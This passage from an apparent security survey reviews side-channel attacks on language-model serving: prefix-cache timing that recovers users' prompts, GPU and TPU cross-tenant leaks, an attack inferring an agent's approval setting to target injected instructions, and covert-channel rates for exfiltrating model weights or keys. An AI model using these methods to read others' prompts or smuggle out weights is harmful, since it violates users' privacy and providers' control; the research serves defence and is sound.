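| Prompts tested | Nothing known | Template known | User's text and answer known |
|---|---|---|---|
| 180 fill-in templates | 56 (4,843) | 170 (3,115) | 102 (4,641) |
| 153 role descriptions | 120 (1,502) | 151 (1,234) | 150 (1,687) |
| 1,000 instructions | 899 (2,183) | 997 (948) | 995 (1,298) |

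The paper's headline success rates are 95% with no prior knowledge, 99% with the template and 98% for finding the template. These rates count partly recovered prompts as successes, so they make the attack look more reliable than the table does. With no prior knowledge, the team fully recovered only 31% of the fill-in prompts, which contained odd symbols and typing errors. Partial recovery can still do harm. The team got a user's monthly income and regular expenses from one long budgeting prompt before failing on the rest.

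Most tokens took fewer than ten guesses, but rare words took many more. In a question about the Frankish Kingdom, the token "Frank" took 4,093 guesses without background knowledge and 24 with some background knowledge.

In one of the paper's examples, an attacker who knew the template of a fitness app needed 60 guesses to learn a user's gender, age, weight and height. That count leaves out filler requests. Under the paper's own rule, each round needs more than 16 fillers before the guesses and more than 16 after them. The tests used one guess per round, so 60 guesses would require about 2,100 requests in total. An attacker could send that many, but a provider could notice them.

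The attack became less effective when more than 200 simulated users were active, because their requests pushed the victim's data out of the GPU's memory. The attacker also couldn't target a specific person unless the prompt contained something identifying, such as an account number. Wu and colleagues did not test a public cloud service, where a guess may go to a different server from the one that holds the victim's data. They reported the attack to several companies, and ByteDance, which employs some of the team, acknowledged it.

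### Testing commercial services

*Auditing Prompt Caching in Language Model APIs* (Gu, Li and colleagues, 2025) tested 17 commercial providers in September and October 2024, using one account as the victim and another as the attacker. The victim sent a prompt of 5,000 random letters, and the attacker then sent one whose first 95% was identical. The researchers compared the attacker's wait with the wait for a completely new prompt, taking 250 measurements of each. They reported caching only if a difference that large would occur by chance less than once in 100 million tests. Each test cost at most $8.44.

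The audit found caching at eight providers. Seven of them (Azure, Deep Infra, Fireworks, Lepton, OpenAI, Perplexity and Replicate) shared a cache between customers in different organisations for at least one model. At OpenAI and Azure, this affected a model that converts text into numbers for searching. OpenAI's GPT-4o mini and Anthropic's Claude 3 Haiku shared caches only within a customer's organisation, as both companies' documentation said.

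The time of a single reply was a fairly good clue but not proof. The team measured how well reply times separated the two kinds of request using average precision, where 1 is a perfect score. Most of the services that cached prompts scored around 0.8. With prompts much shorter than 1,000 tokens, the score fell towards chance.

In these tests the attacker already knew almost the whole prompt. Someone with a confidential document could use the method to check whether anyone had recently submitted it to the service, if it came at the start of the prompt or after text the attacker also knew. Gu and colleagues could not recover unknown prompts token by token. One more matching token saved too little time for them to detect reliably over the internet, and a wrong token ruined every later guess. Repeating a measurement didn't help much, because the attacker's first attempt put the guess into the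 cache.

Wu and colleagues avoided much of this difficulty because SGLang's scheduler visibly changed the order of replies when a single token matched. Their results show what is possible on a server that behaves this way, but the audit is better evidence of what an outsider could have learned from commercial services in 2024. Gu and colleagues also doubt that the timing attack in *The Early Bird Catches the Leak* would work in practice. The attack ran without network delays, required the attacker to clear the cache, and took more than 200 measurements per token.

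Providers' rules make the attack harder still. *Don't Break the Cache* (2026) reports that in January 2026, OpenAI and Anthropic cached only prompts of at least 1,024 tokens on the models it lists, and Google required 4,096 for Gemini 2.5 Pro. An attacker would have to know that much of the prompt before guessing any more of it. Cached text also disappears quickly. *TokTier* (2026) analysed records from 43 developers who used coding agents and found that the cache still held 96% of the next request on average after a pause of less than a minute, but only 17% after more than an hour.

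### New ways to lose the separation

The minimum length offers little protection to users of popular coding agents, because these programs put long, publicly known instructions before the user's request, and an attacker can copy them. *KeyPooling* (2026) points this out in a study of relays, which forward many customers' requests to a model provider. If a relay sends all the requests through one account, the provider treats the relay's customers as one and lets them share a cache. The team observed reuse between customers in five relay configurations that it had deliberately set up to share accounts. A provider that keeps a separate cache for each customer therefore protects a relay's customers only if the relay tells it who they are.

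Some engines also reuse stored results from the middle of a prompt. This helps services that look up documents and add them to the customer's question, since the same document may follow different text each time. An attacker then no longer has to know how the victim's prompt begins to test whether a document is in the cache. *Agent-Assisted Side-Channel Attacks on Non-Prefix KV Cache in RAG* (2026) measured an average wait of 8,120 milliseconds when the document was not cached and 7,656 when it was. The difference is under 6%, so an attacker may need repeated measurements to tell the two apart.

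*Characterizing Contention-Induced Reliability Collapse in KV-Cache Timing Side Channels* (2026) describes how the timing signal becomes unreliable when many requests compete for a server, which limits what an attacker can learn from one reply. Providers can't depend on this for protection, because an attacker can wait until the server is less busy.

### Separate caches and what they cost

A provider can stop these leaks between customers by giving each customer a separate cache. One way to do this is to include a secret value for each customer, called a salt, when computing the labels. The same text then produces different labels for different customers, so their requests never match. After Gu and colleagues reported their results in October 2024, at least five providers made changes, such as ending cache sharing between organisations. OpenAI fixed its search model before the paper came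 out.

Many providers separate organisations rather than individual users, so a company's employees can still learn about each other's prompts. This matters if some handle information the others shouldn't see. Gu and colleagues suggest that such a company create separate organisations for different groups of staff.

How much reuse is lost by giving each customer a separate cache depends on how much text different customers have in common. Gu and colleagues expected the loss to be small, because two strangers rarely send prompts with long identical openings. Coding agents have weakened that argument, because an agent starts different customers' sessions with the same standard instructions, but most of what it reuses comes from its own session. *Inference Economics of Enterprise Coding Agents* (2026) reports that the cache supplied 99.3% of the 15.31 billion input tokens in one company's use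 of Claude Code, which resends the accumulated session with every request. Separate caches still allow reuse within a session, and what they lose is mainly the standard instructions.

Suppose those instructions are 20,000 tokens long. *Science Prediction Universe* (2026) lists Claude Opus 5.5's October 2026 prices as $5 per million tokens to store text in the cache and $0.20 to read it back. Storing the instructions would cost 10 cents and reading them 0.4 cents. With separate caches, each customer pays the 10 cents when they start work and again after a long break. The provider's own costs are probably lower than these prices, but it also needs memory for many copies of the same instructions.

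A provider can instead keep one shared cache and delay replies so that reused text takes as long as new text. The provider still saves computing time, but customers lose the faster replies. *Mirage* (2026), which proposes a defence against timing attacks, assumes that the attacker watches when every word of the answer arrives. Delaying only the first word may not be enough against that attacker. *CacheSolidarity* (Pennas, Papaioannou and colleagues, 2026) isolates only some of the stored text, so customers can still share the rest.

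Wu and colleagues recommend limiting how many requests a customer can send and how much control they have over each one. They also suggest that schedulers ignore small differences in matching text. These measures slow down guessing, whereas separate caches remove the match the attacker is looking for.

### Models that compress the conversation

Some newer models, including Qwen3.5 and Nemotron 3 Super, replace part of the KV cache with a recurrent state, a fixed-size block of numbers that the model updates with each token. The state therefore mixes information from the whole conversation. A service can delete the KV cache entries for one sentence, but no part of the recurrent state corresponds to that sentence alone.

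Fu, Liu and colleagues (2026), in *Privacy Leakage from Recurrent State in LLM Inference*, tested what an attacker could learn from this state. They trained classifiers on conversations whose private details they knew, then tried them on other people's conversations. The classifiers needed only a small, noisy sample of the state to predict facts that a user had supplied, an app's hidden rules and personal attributes such as age, even after the conversation had moved on to public topics. Their predictions were better than a baseline that used only the training labels, but this is a much weaker result than recovering a prompt word for word.

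An ordinary customer can't read the state, but the attacker in this experiment might get part of it if a service stored it carelessly or moved it between machines. The team also tested two attackers who measured power use instead. One had physical access to the device, and the other had an unprivileged account on a host with an A100 and could read the whole GPU's power use while the victim's model ran in a MIG instance. The second attacker could infer a user's age group or similar age label from the readings, but only if the service let them repeatedly add public requests to the victim's session. The victims were the team's own test workloads, with invented histories or synthetic authors.

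Separate prefix caches would not stop either kind of attack. A service needs to protect a saved recurrent state as carefully as the conversation it came from, and delete it when the user deletes that conversation. Operators can also stop tenants from reading the power use of a shared GPU. According to Fu and colleagues, NVIDIA already recommended turning off these readings on GPUs divided with MIG, after researchers had used them to identify another tenant's model.

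## What can a neighbour infer from delays on shared hardware?

A tenant who cannot read a shared GPU's power use can still time their own programs. When two programs need the same part of a machine at the same moment, one has to wait, which engineers call contention. Unlike the prefix-cache attacker, an attacker who watches for these delays doesn't have to send requests to the victim's service. They do need to run a program on the same machine, so someone who can only send prompts to a model cannot carry out this attack.

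The simplest case is a GPU on which tenants take turns. Suppose a turn lasts up to 2 milliseconds and the attacker's program needs 3 milliseconds of work. The program has to stop after its first turn and wait for the neighbour. If it finishes after 3.4 milliseconds, the neighbour ran for 0.4 milliseconds, and if it finishes after 5 milliseconds, the neighbour used a full turn. By repeating this measurement thousands of times, the attacker can trace how the neighbour's work rises and falls.

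Kim, Lim and colleagues (*TIMESLICE-SANDWICH*, 2026) used this method to identify which of 20 image-recognition models a neighbour was training. They recorded the delays that each model caused, then trained a classifier to match new recordings to these. Most published contention attacks on GPUs work this way, so they can recognise only what the attacker has already recorded. Across three generations of NVIDIA GPUs, the average F1 score was 94.4%. (F1 counts both wrong and missed identifications, and 100% means there were none.) With other programs running in the background, the average fell to 73.7%, and the worst result was 50.2%.

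### An AI agent's approval setting

In *PolicySniff*, Fu, Shao and colleagues (2026) used the same timing method to learn how an operator had configured an AI agent. Some operators instruct their agent to ask the user before a consequential action, such as deleting files, while others let it act without asking. An attacker who plans to hide malicious instructions in a document would prefer to target an agent that doesn't ask.

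The team tested Qwen3-30B-A3B, a mixture-of-experts model, which uses only a few of its many component networks (experts) for each token. The approval instruction affects which experts the model uses for the task that follows, even if the engine processed and cached the instruction earlier. The software in this test ran each chosen expert separately, so the processing time depended on which experts the model used. In one set of tests, requests under the "ask first" instruction finished about 83 milliseconds sooner on average.

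In the main study, the attacker and the victim shared one MIG instance of an A100. The attacker identified which of two settings was active with a balanced accuracy of 94.17%, compared with 50% for guessing. Accuracy was still 88.82% on tasks where the agent made the same decision under both settings, so watching the agent's actions would not have revealed which setting was active.

The conditions strongly favoured the attacker, who knew the exact task and both possible instructions, and had already timed the model on that task under each instruction. The tasks were synthetic, the victim handled one request at a time, and no third tenant was active. The attacker's measurements also raised the victim's median response time from 2.5 to 7.5 seconds, which an operator would probably notice. Gentler probing raised it only to 3.8 seconds but reduced the attack's accuracy to 62.5%.

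Popular serving engines may not leak the setting in this way. vLLM's routine for running experts started the same set of GPU programs in all 360 steps the team recorded. However, those steps were recorded while the model was writing an answer, and the attack targets the earlier stage in which the model reads the task.

### Leaks between MIG instances

A timing program in a neighbouring MIG instance detected nothing in the *PolicySniff* tests, because tenants in different instances don't take turns on the same processing units. But researchers have found other parts of the GPU that the instances still share.

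Gu, Levine and colleagues (2026), in *Behind Bars*, studied an H100's L2 cache, which MIG divides between instances. They confirmed that one instance cannot push another's data out of the cache. However, memory barriers in one instance slowed certain reads in the others. A memory barrier makes earlier reads and writes finish before later ones begin. Ordinary applications rarely issue barriers directly, but trigger them every time they start a GPU program.

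A language model starts GPU programs in a pattern that depends on the model and on whether it is reading a prompt or writing an answer. An attacker in one instance could time their own reads to identify the model running in another and estimate the number of tokens in the prompt and the answer. The attacker could also identify which of several known graphs (networks of linked data) a program in the other instance was processing.

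The team reported the problem to NVIDIA in June 2025. NVIDIA asked the team to keep the finding private for three months and lifted the restriction in October. AMD's MI300X divides a GPU in a similar way, but the team could not test it because they had no access to one.

Nazaraliyev and colleagues found two more shared parts in NVIDIA's GH200. When this module's GPU often reads data in the host's memory, the system moves that data into the GPU's own memory. All MIG instances share the 256 hardware counters that track these reads. If one tenant's activity takes over the counters, another tenant's data moves later than it should. The driver that moves the data also serves every tenant, so it responds more slowly to one while it is busy with another.

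The covert channel between instances used the counters and carried about 8,500 bits per second, with 1.5% of the bits wrong. A channel that used delays in the driver carried 8,100 bits per second but worked in only about half of the attempts.

The driver's delays also revealed what a victim was doing when the victim was not cooperating with the attacker. The attacker could tell which of 20 language models the victim was running with up to 94% accuracy. When the researchers trained a classifier on recordings from one provider's machine and tested it on another's, it was right 72% of the time, compared with 5% for random guessing. The attacker could also identify which of 25 standard CPU benchmarks a tenant was running with up to 89% accuracy, although that tenant was not using the GPU.

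These victims were real programs, but they differed from a commercial service. The largest language model among them had only about 3 billion parameters. The test on a second provider's machine relied on the burst of activity when a model loads, whereas a commercial server may load a model once and then run it for days.

*PAGE404* is best known for estimating the combined length of a prompt and its answer with an average error of 4.6 tokens. The team used 20 prompts of 8 to 18 tokens, with answers of 9 to 128 tokens, so nearly all the variation came from the answers. The victim was the 1-billion-parameter version of Google's Gemma 3, which handled one request at a time and took about 39 seconds to generate 128 tokens. At that speed, 4.6 tokens take about 1.4 seconds. Commercial servers generate text much faster and process many customers' requests together, so isolating one answer would be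 much harder.

NVIDIA acknowledged the findings but does not consider them a security issue. It replied that the leakage is coarse and that tenants who don't trust one another don't share NVLink. Nazaraliyev and colleagues answer that the attack does not require tenants to share an NVLink connection. They add that on machines with several GH200s, tenants could still delay each other through the driver.

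The researchers are right about NVLink, since the attack works through the counters and the driver. NVIDIA is also right that the leakage is coarse, because the attacker learned lengths and program names but none of the text. But NVIDIA advertises MIG as strong hardware isolation, and a customer who relies on that would not expect a neighbour to learn which model they run.

Separate virtual machines do not necessarily prevent such leaks. NVIDIA does not offer virtual GPUs on the GH200, so tenants who share one through MIG get containers. On other NVIDIA GPUs, Jin, Guo and Zhang demonstrated two attacks between virtual machines through the cache that stores address translations. MIGraine, a study cited by Nazaraliyev and colleagues, found leakage between MIG instances even when the provider had set them up as separate virtual GPUs.

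### Leaks between GPUs

A tenant with a whole GPU doesn't share its counters or caches with anyone by default, but a direct link to other GPUs can change that. In *Spy in the GPU-box*, Dutta, Naghibijouybari and colleagues (2022) were the first to demonstrate this kind of attack between GPUs. They used an NVIDIA DGX-1, a server with eight P100 GPUs, on which a program on one GPU can use another's memory through NVLink.

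Researchers found that when one GPU reads data from another GPU's memory, the data is cached on the GPU whose memory holds it. An attacker on one GPU could therefore fill part of another GPU's L2 cache with their own data. If some of that data later took longer to read, the victim's program had pushed it out of the cache. In the researchers' tests, an attacker used these delays to recognise which application was running on the other GPU and to work out how many neurons a small neural network had in one layer. Two cooperating programs also used the delays to exchange data at 3.95 megabytes per second, with an error rate of 1.3%.

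This proof of concept ran on a laboratory server, against victims much simpler than a large language model. The attack also requires the attacker's program to place data in the other GPU's memory, which a provider would not normally allow between customers. The underlying effect also occurs on GPUs other than the P100. In their work on agents, Fu and colleagues used a helper program to send data from one A100 to another through the second GPU's cache, and 99.994% of the bits arrived correctly.

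*NVBleed* (Zhang, Marquez and colleagues, 2025) examines traffic on the links between GPUs instead of the caches. If an attacker repeatedly copies a small amount of data over an NVLink connection, the copies take longer when a victim is using the same connection. The team tested this on a DGX-1 and on a rented Google Cloud machine with V100 GPUs, with the attacker and victim on different GPUs. On the Google machine, cooperating programs communicated at 70,590 bits per second with a 4.78% error rate.

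The attacker also tried to identify which of 18 applications a victim was running. Eight were molecular simulations, and each of the other ten trained a machine-learning model, small by current standards, on images of handwritten digits. Using only delays, the attacker identified the application on the Google machine with an F1 score of up to 96.8% when the victim used two GPUs and up to 73.4% when it used eight. In another test, the victim used the graphics program Blender to draw one of 50 animated characters, and the attacker identified the character with an F1 score of 86.9%.

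*NVBleed* also reports a leak between virtual machines on Google Cloud. The team rented one machine with four V100s and divided it into two virtual machines with two GPUs each, so it did not spy on another Google customer. The experiment shows that a leak is possible if a provider gives linked GPUs to different customers, but not that Google does this.

The separation between these virtual machines prevented the attacker from competing with the victim for the link, so the attacker read the GPU's traffic counters instead of measuring delays. Programmers use these counters to find out why a program is slow. The counters on the attacker's GPU showed a pattern related to the victim's traffic, even though the two virtual machines exchanged no data. From this pattern, the attacker identified the Blender character with an F1 score of 88.6%.

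NVIDIA released an optional restriction on these counters in 2019. But a tenant who controls a whole virtual machine can often install an older driver without it, and the victim doesn't have to be using the older driver too. Reading the counters less often didn't fully solve the problem. At one reading per second, the F1 score for the characters in the team's tests was still above 40%, compared with 2% for guessing.

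NVIDIA introduced the P100 in 2016 and the V100 in 2017. *NVBleed* left newer links and switch chips for later work. Nazaraliyev and colleagues note that newer links are so fast that an attacker would struggle to send enough traffic to cause a delay.

### Leaks through the host's memory

GPUs with no direct link can still compete for the host's memory. Their reads and writes may pass through the same memory controller, the part of the processor that handles access to the memory chips. The IOMMU adds to this traffic because it reads tables in the host's memory to check where each GPU may write.

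*A Footprint-Sensitive Cross-GPU Timing Channel Through the Shared Host Memory Subsystem* (Song, Cao and colleagues, 2026) showed that an attacker on one GPU can time reads of their own data to detect when a victim's GPU is competing for shared host memory. The delay depends mainly on how many different areas of memory the victim's GPU writes to. At the same transfer rate, a victim that kept reusing a small area caused almost no delay, while one that wrote across a large area was easy to detect.

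Turning off the IOMMU removed the signal on the one machine where the team could do so. Operators should still leave it on, because a compromised GPU with unrestricted access to the host's memory is a much greater danger than this leak. The delay also almost vanished when the attacker and victim used different memory controllers, so a provider could reduce the leak by placing tenants on separate controllers.

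Two cooperating programs on a server with Blackwell-generation workstation GPUs exchanged 20 bits per second. A 512-bit message arrived without errors, but in later attempts 1% to 2% of the bits were wrong. At 100 bits per second, the error rate rose to about 9%.

On the same server, the attacker estimated the length of language models' answers from how long each period of activity lasted. The models had 0.5 to 14 billion parameters, with some of their weights in the host's memory, where operators put them when a model doesn't fit on the GPU. The estimates had a rank correlation of 0.99 with the true lengths, where 1 means that they put every answer in the right order by length.

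That figure comes from tests in which the researchers fixed the length of each answer. When the model stopped on its own, the correlation was between 0.71 and 0.80. Both results exclude runs in which the attacker could not tell where one request ended and the next began. With the three larger models, the attack succeeded in six of nine runs. It needed gaps of about two seconds between requests, and at one second or less the answers ran together. Other programs also had to be using the host's memory heavily, although the attacker could create that load by using extra resources.

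The attacker could sometimes tell that a model had refused a request, because refusals were shorter than answers. Balanced accuracy was 95.5% on the 0.5-billion-parameter version of Qwen2.5. On the 14-billion-parameter version, two of three runs gave 65% and 82%, and the third failed. The method was unreliable on Llama 3.1 and useless on Mistral 7B, which answered most of the forbidden requests at full length.

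Song and colleagues then tried a more typical service, in which vLLM used LMCache to move a 7-billion-parameter model's KV cache to the host's memory. The attacker could not tell whether the model was active. Even when the server handled 48 requests at once, the detection score stayed between 0.495 and 0.497, where 0.5 is chance.

The likely reason is that this server wrote to the host's memory in bursts of about 16 milliseconds, with long gaps between them. In artificial tests, the team found no leak when the average transfer rate was below about 2 gigabytes per second. But the service that didn't leak ran on a different machine from the ones that did, so the hardware may explain part of the difference.

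In the tests, the attacker and victim had separate processes, containers and user accounts, but not separate virtual machines. For now, the attack mainly concerns tenants who run a model partly from the host's memory and handle one request at a time.

### How much a covert channel can carry

If an attacker's planted program cannot send data out over the network, how much the attacker can steal depends on the speed of the covert channel. The weights of a model with 70 billion parameters, stored at 2 bytes each, fill 140 gigabytes, or 1.12 trillion bits. At 20 bits per second, sending them would take about 1,800 years, while sending a 256-bit encryption key would take about 13 seconds.

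The table gives the same calculation for the other channels. The times assume that each channel runs without interruption, and they exclude error correction.

| Shared part | Bits per second | 256-bit key | 140 GB of weights | Source |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Host memory | 20 | 13 seconds | 1,800 years | Song and colleagues |
| Counters on a GH200 | 8,500 | 0.03 seconds | 4.2 years | Nazaraliyev and colleagues |
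| NVLink between V100s | 70,000 | 0.004 seconds | 185 days | Zhang and colleagues |
| L2 cache of another P100 | 31.6 million | Under 0.001 seconds | 10 hours | Dutta and colleagues |

At an error rate of 1.5%, about four bits of a 256-bit key would arrive wrong, but the sender could fix that by repeating the key a few times. Even a key this small may open the storage that holds the weights, and the attacker could then download them over an ordinary connection.

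An attacker could shrink the weights before sending them by storing each parameter in 4 bits instead of 16, which would cut every transfer time in the table to a quarter but make the model slightly less accurate. The GH200 channel would still need about a year and the NVLink channel about 46 days. The planted program would have to keep running beside its partner for that whole time, without either tenant moving to another machine. Only the cache channel between P100s is fast enough to make stealing a large model's weights practical.

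## Are TPUs and other custom chips exposed in the same way?

Nearly all the hardware attacks described so far targeted NVIDIA GPUs. Google's TPUs and Amazon's Trainium chips have different drivers and links, and each company rents them out in its own way, so some of the attacks can't work on them. Others don't depend on the accelerator. The rest might work, but nobody appears to have published a test.

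### How Google rents out TPUs

A customer who rents TPUs gets one or more virtual machines with direct access to the chips. According to Google Cloud's *TPU architecture*, the customer has root access and can run any code. A slice, Google's term for a set of linked chips, can contain from one chip to several thousand.

Every machine type in Google Cloud's *TPU machines in accelerator-optimized machine family* has at least one whole chip, so two customers who rent TPUs should never run programs on the same chip at the same time. Customers of a model service can still share a chip, because a serving engine can process their requests together on a TPU as it does on a GPU.

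Whether two customers can share a TPU host depends on the chip generation. Every virtual machine with TPU7x (Ironwood) chips takes a full host with four chips. The older v6e (Trillium) has eight chips per host, and Google Cloud's *TPU v6e* lists three virtual machine sizes for it.

| Virtual machine | Chips | Share of the host | Host memory |
|---|---|---|---|
| TPU7x | 4 | All | 960 GB |
| v6e, smallest | 1 | One eighth | 176 GB |
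| v6e, middle | 4 | Half | 720 GB |
| v6e, largest | 8 | All | 1,440 GB |

Larger TPU v6e slices fill whole hosts, so only customers who rent one or four chips leave part of a host free. Google Cloud does not say whether another customer can rent the remaining chips. The hardware would allow it, since a one-chip machine gets only a quarter of a physical network card. Google intends the one-chip size mainly for testing, which suggests that few commercial services run on it.

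These documents don't cover Google's newest chips, the TPU 8t for training and the TPU 8i for running models. StorageReview's *Google Announces TPU 8t Sunfish and TPU 8i Zebrafish* reports that the two use the same host platform.

### Who shares the links between TPUs

Different customers' slices can be in the same supercomputer. In TPU v4, copper cables connect 64 chips into a block called a cube, and optical switches connect up to 64 cubes. The switches use tiny mirrors to direct light from one cube to another. Jouppi, Kurian and colleagues (2023), in *TPU v4*, say the switches allow "air gapped" isolation between slices, because data has no path between two cubes unless the mirrors connect them.

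*Resiliency at Scale* (Zu, Ghaffarkhah and colleagues, 2024) reports that each job also has sole use of its links, and that the system clears the links' data buffers before a new job starts. An attacker running a neighbouring job would then have no shared traffic to time, unlike in the *NVBleed* tests on NVLink.

The optical switches don't separate two small slices inside one cube, because fixed cables connect their chips. Isolation between them depends on how Google's software configures the switches built into the chips. On one day in November 2022, 29% of TPU v4 slices were smaller than a cube, and 2.5% had only one or two chips, though each host has four. The count doesn't distinguish customers' jobs from Google's own.

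Both papers describe TPU v4. Their evidence doesn't cover the v6e, because the v6e uses a flat network without cubes. The v6e is the only current generation in which customers might share a host.

### Trainium

AWS rents out Trainium chips through EC2 virtual machines. The first generation came with either one chip or 16, which raises the same question of who uses the rest of the host when a customer rents only one chip. There appears to be no public test of whether one Trainium customer can spy on or disrupt another.

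AWS does have to patch the ordinary software around the chips. In May 2026, it released new machine images for its Trainium and Inferentia chips to fix flaws in the Linux kernel (AWS, 2026). Customers had to start new virtual machines from these images to get the fix.

### Which GPU attacks carry over

Flaws in serving, scheduling and model-loading software can also affect TPUs and other custom chips, because the vulnerable code runs on the host's CPU. For example, Google supports PyTorch on TPUs, and a malicious pickle file runs its code while PyTorch loads it, before the accelerator does any work. Prefix-cache timing can also leak information on these chips, since the timing difference comes from the engine reusing stored results. Operators still need to check each flaw, because the TPU version of an engine may leave out the vulnerable component.

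Hypervisor flaws also matter if customers share a host. Google Cloud's *Security bulletins* (2026) describe a memory error (CVE-2026-53359) in the code that translates virtual machines' addresses on x86 processors. The hosts of all three TPU generations covered in Google Cloud's guide use x86 processors. Google patched its hosts while they were running and saw no evidence of exploitation in production. Another flaw, CVE-2026-64561, could have let an attacker escape from a virtual machine, and Google Cloud (2026) again reported no exploitation. A customer with a host to itself has no neighbours there to attack, but could still use an escape to reach the provider's own systems.

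Flaws in NVIDIA's driver and container tools don't carry over to TPUs or other custom chips. For example, AWS's *ALAS2023NVIDIA-2026-289* (2026) covers a driver flaw that lets a user set the wrong permissions on a critical resource. A host with only TPUs doesn't need that driver.

But TPUs need their own driver and firmware, which can have the same types of flaws. Intruder describes one in the firmware of the Edge TPU, a small chip that Google uses in its Pixel phones and in boards for developers. A calculation could produce a number too large for its reserved space, which made the firmware write outside its intended memory (CVE-2026-0150). CVEFeed's *CVE-2026-0150* rates the flaw high severity and lists a firmware update as the fix. In 2024, Google fixed a flaw in the TPU software on its phones that could reveal data left in memory (Vulners' *CVE-2024-32914* (2025)).

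Neither flaw is known to affect data-centre TPUs. An attacker needed root access to use the firmware flaw, which makes it much less useful on a phone. That requirement would not protect a rented TPU machine, because every customer already has root access.

Rowhammer is possible in principle on TPUs because they store data in HBM, which is not immune to it. But an attacker with a TPU to themselves would damage only their own data. To reach other users, they would need a way from the chip to the host. GPUBreach found one through NVIDIA's driver, but an attack on a TPU would need a different one.

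Many contention attacks also require the attacker and victim to share a chip. Tenants who don't take turns on the same TPU can't time each other's use of it, and the counters that Nazaraliyev and colleagues used are part of an NVIDIA module.

The host's memory is a more likely source of leaks, though Song and colleagues found almost no signal between GPUs that used different memory controllers. A v6e host has two groups of processors, each with its own memory, and a four-chip machine uses one group, so two such machines on one host should leak little this way. One-chip machines could share a group, so a leak between them would be more likely.

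### What researchers have measured on Edge TPUs

The published attacks on TPU hardware mainly concern the Edge TPU. In *TPUXtract* (Kurian, Dubey and colleagues, 2025; first published in December 2024), a team at North Carolina State University used the chip's electromagnetic emissions to work out the structure of the model running on it, including the type and size of each layer but not the weights.

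The team took the fan and heat sink off a Coral Dev Board, a small computer with an Edge TPU, and moved a probe across the chip to find where its signal was strongest. They recorded the signal there while the victim's model ran. For each layer, they ran every plausible configuration (up to 5,530) on the same board and chose the one whose signal best matched the recording. Earlier attacks relied on classifiers trained in advance, which failed on models unlike those in their training data.

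The team tested 18 image-processing models and recovered 14 without error. Average accuracy was 99.91%, and the mistakes were small, such as reading a layer with 965 nodes as one with 963. In 17 of the models, some layers take input from several earlier ones, and the team assumed that the attacker had guessed these connections correctly. After a wrong guess, the method could still identify the layers that followed.

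Each layer took about three hours. At that rate, the smallest model, with 28 layers, would take three and a half days and the largest, with 242, about a month. The attacker also had to be able to load their own models onto the device. The team reported the vulnerability to Google.

### A defence for chips already in use

Several of the same researchers then developed a defence against theft of the weights, which they describe in the 2026 version of *No TPU Left Behind* (Kurian, Dubey and colleagues). The defence doesn't stop TPUXtract, because it assumes that the attacker already knows the model's structure.

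An attacker who wants the weights normally combines many recordings of the same calculation to remove the noise. The defence varies the calculation between runs. The developer trains several versions of each layer's weights that work in any combination, and the device picks one version per layer at random for each run. Ten layers with three versions each give 59,049 combinations. Training also rewards differences between the versions, because similar versions would produce similar signals.

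The Edge TPU has no instruction for choosing between versions, so the team used arithmetic. To select the second of three versions, the chip multiplies the first and third by 0 and the second by 1, then adds the results. This requires no hardware or firmware changes, but it makes the chip do extra work.

The team measured leakage by comparing the chip's signal for a fixed input with its signal for varying inputs. The score is the difference between the two average signals divided by the uncertainty in that difference, and a score above 4.5 counts as a detectable leak. On a small network that reads handwritten digits, two versions per layer reduced the second layer's peak score from 312 to 101. The first layer's peak score barely changed, from 155 to 152, because much of its signal comes from the input, which the defence doesn't protect.

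With eight very different versions, most of the second layer's scores fell below 4.5, though its peak stayed slightly above. The first layer's peak was 42. But this test used 20,000 recordings instead of 100,000. The score grows with the square root of the number of recordings, so with 100,000 these scores would probably be about 2.2 times as high. An attacker with more time might therefore still find a usable signal. The team measured leakage and did not try to steal the protected weights.

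On EfficientNet, a larger image-recognition model, the team protected only the first two layers, with three versions of each. Leakage from those layers fell by 71% and 49%, and accuracy dropped only from 87.4% to 87.1%. But the model took 62 milliseconds per image instead of 19.5, which is a large slowdown for protecting two layers.

### Why a probe says little about a neighbour

A tenant in a data centre can't remove the heat sink from another customer's TPU or hold a probe over it, and can measure only what software and shared hardware expose. Tenants can sometimes observe physical signals indirectly, as when researchers read a shared GPU's power use. A provider should therefore check that TPU tenants can't read one another's power use or temperature, which the Edge TPU studies don't test.

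The chips and their workloads also differ greatly. The Edge TPU performs about 4 trillion operations per second on small image models, while a v6e performs up to 1,836 trillion and may run one part of a language model spread over many chips. *No TPU Left Behind* notes that nobody had yet demonstrated this type of attack on a language model on an edge device. The results are more relevant to attacks by someone who steals a device or works inside a data centre than to attacks by another cloud customer.

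### How much outsiders have tested data-centre TPUs

There appear to be no published experiments in which one cloud TPU customer attacked another, and no security advisories or public bug-bounty findings about flaws in data-centre TPUs or their drivers. But Google Cloud had issued 51 numbered security bulletins in 2026 by 7 August, so a relevant flaw could be in one that doesn't mention TPUs prominently.

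The closest thing to an outside test is a review of Private AI Compute, a Google service that runs AI requests from phones on TPUs in its data centres. *Private AI Compute in the Cloud* (Anderson, Bakos Lang et al., 2025) reports that the security company NCC Group spent 100 person-days on the review at Google's request. NCC Group found 11 problems, none of them a flaw in the TPU itself, and rated three as medium risk, four as low and four as informational.

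That is weak evidence about the chip, because the consultants covered the TPU platform only in a review of the whole system's architecture, which took 21 of the 100 person-days. They spent most of the remaining time on encryption, the servers that receive requests, and the relay that hides users' internet addresses. They also recommended that Google test the running system to confirm that its protections worked as designed.

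The service also differs from a rented TPU in that its users can only send requests, while a customer who rents a TPU gets a command line on the machine. Google's *Private AI Compute in the cloud* (2025) says that nobody can open a command line on the service's machines. Google also planned to extend its bug-bounty programme to cover Private AI Compute specifically, which would give outside researchers more reason to look for flaws in it.

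The lack of published flaws is weak evidence that TPUs are safe. Researchers can buy an NVIDIA workstation card, turn off its protections and hammer its memory for days, but most can only rent a data-centre TPU. Google has also published less about how its chips work. Because Google runs the hosts, it can fix many flaws without asking customers to install anything, so some may never become public.

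### Does renting out whole chips make TPUs safer?

There is a good case that giving each tenant a whole TPU chip reduces exposure. The tenant shares none of the chip's processing units, caches or memory with other tenants, which rules out many of the GPU attacks without any need to detect them. A tenant with a full-host TPU7x machine also doesn't share the host's CPUs or memory. And because the customer gets a virtual machine instead of bare metal, Google keeps control of the layer underneath and can reset it between rentals.

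The benefit comes from how Google allocates the chips, though, and a GPU customer with a dedicated host gets much of it too. Comparing a TPU reserved for one customer with a shared GPU would overstate how much safety comes from the TPU's design.

Whole-chip rental leaves some risks. Chips pass from one customer to the next, so Google has to clear their main memory as well as the links' buffers. Tenants still share the data centre's network and the software that assigns machines. Whole-chip rental also does little to protect someone who only sends prompts to a model on a TPU, because other users' requests go through the same serving engine.

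## Which of these attacks have happened outside the laboratory?

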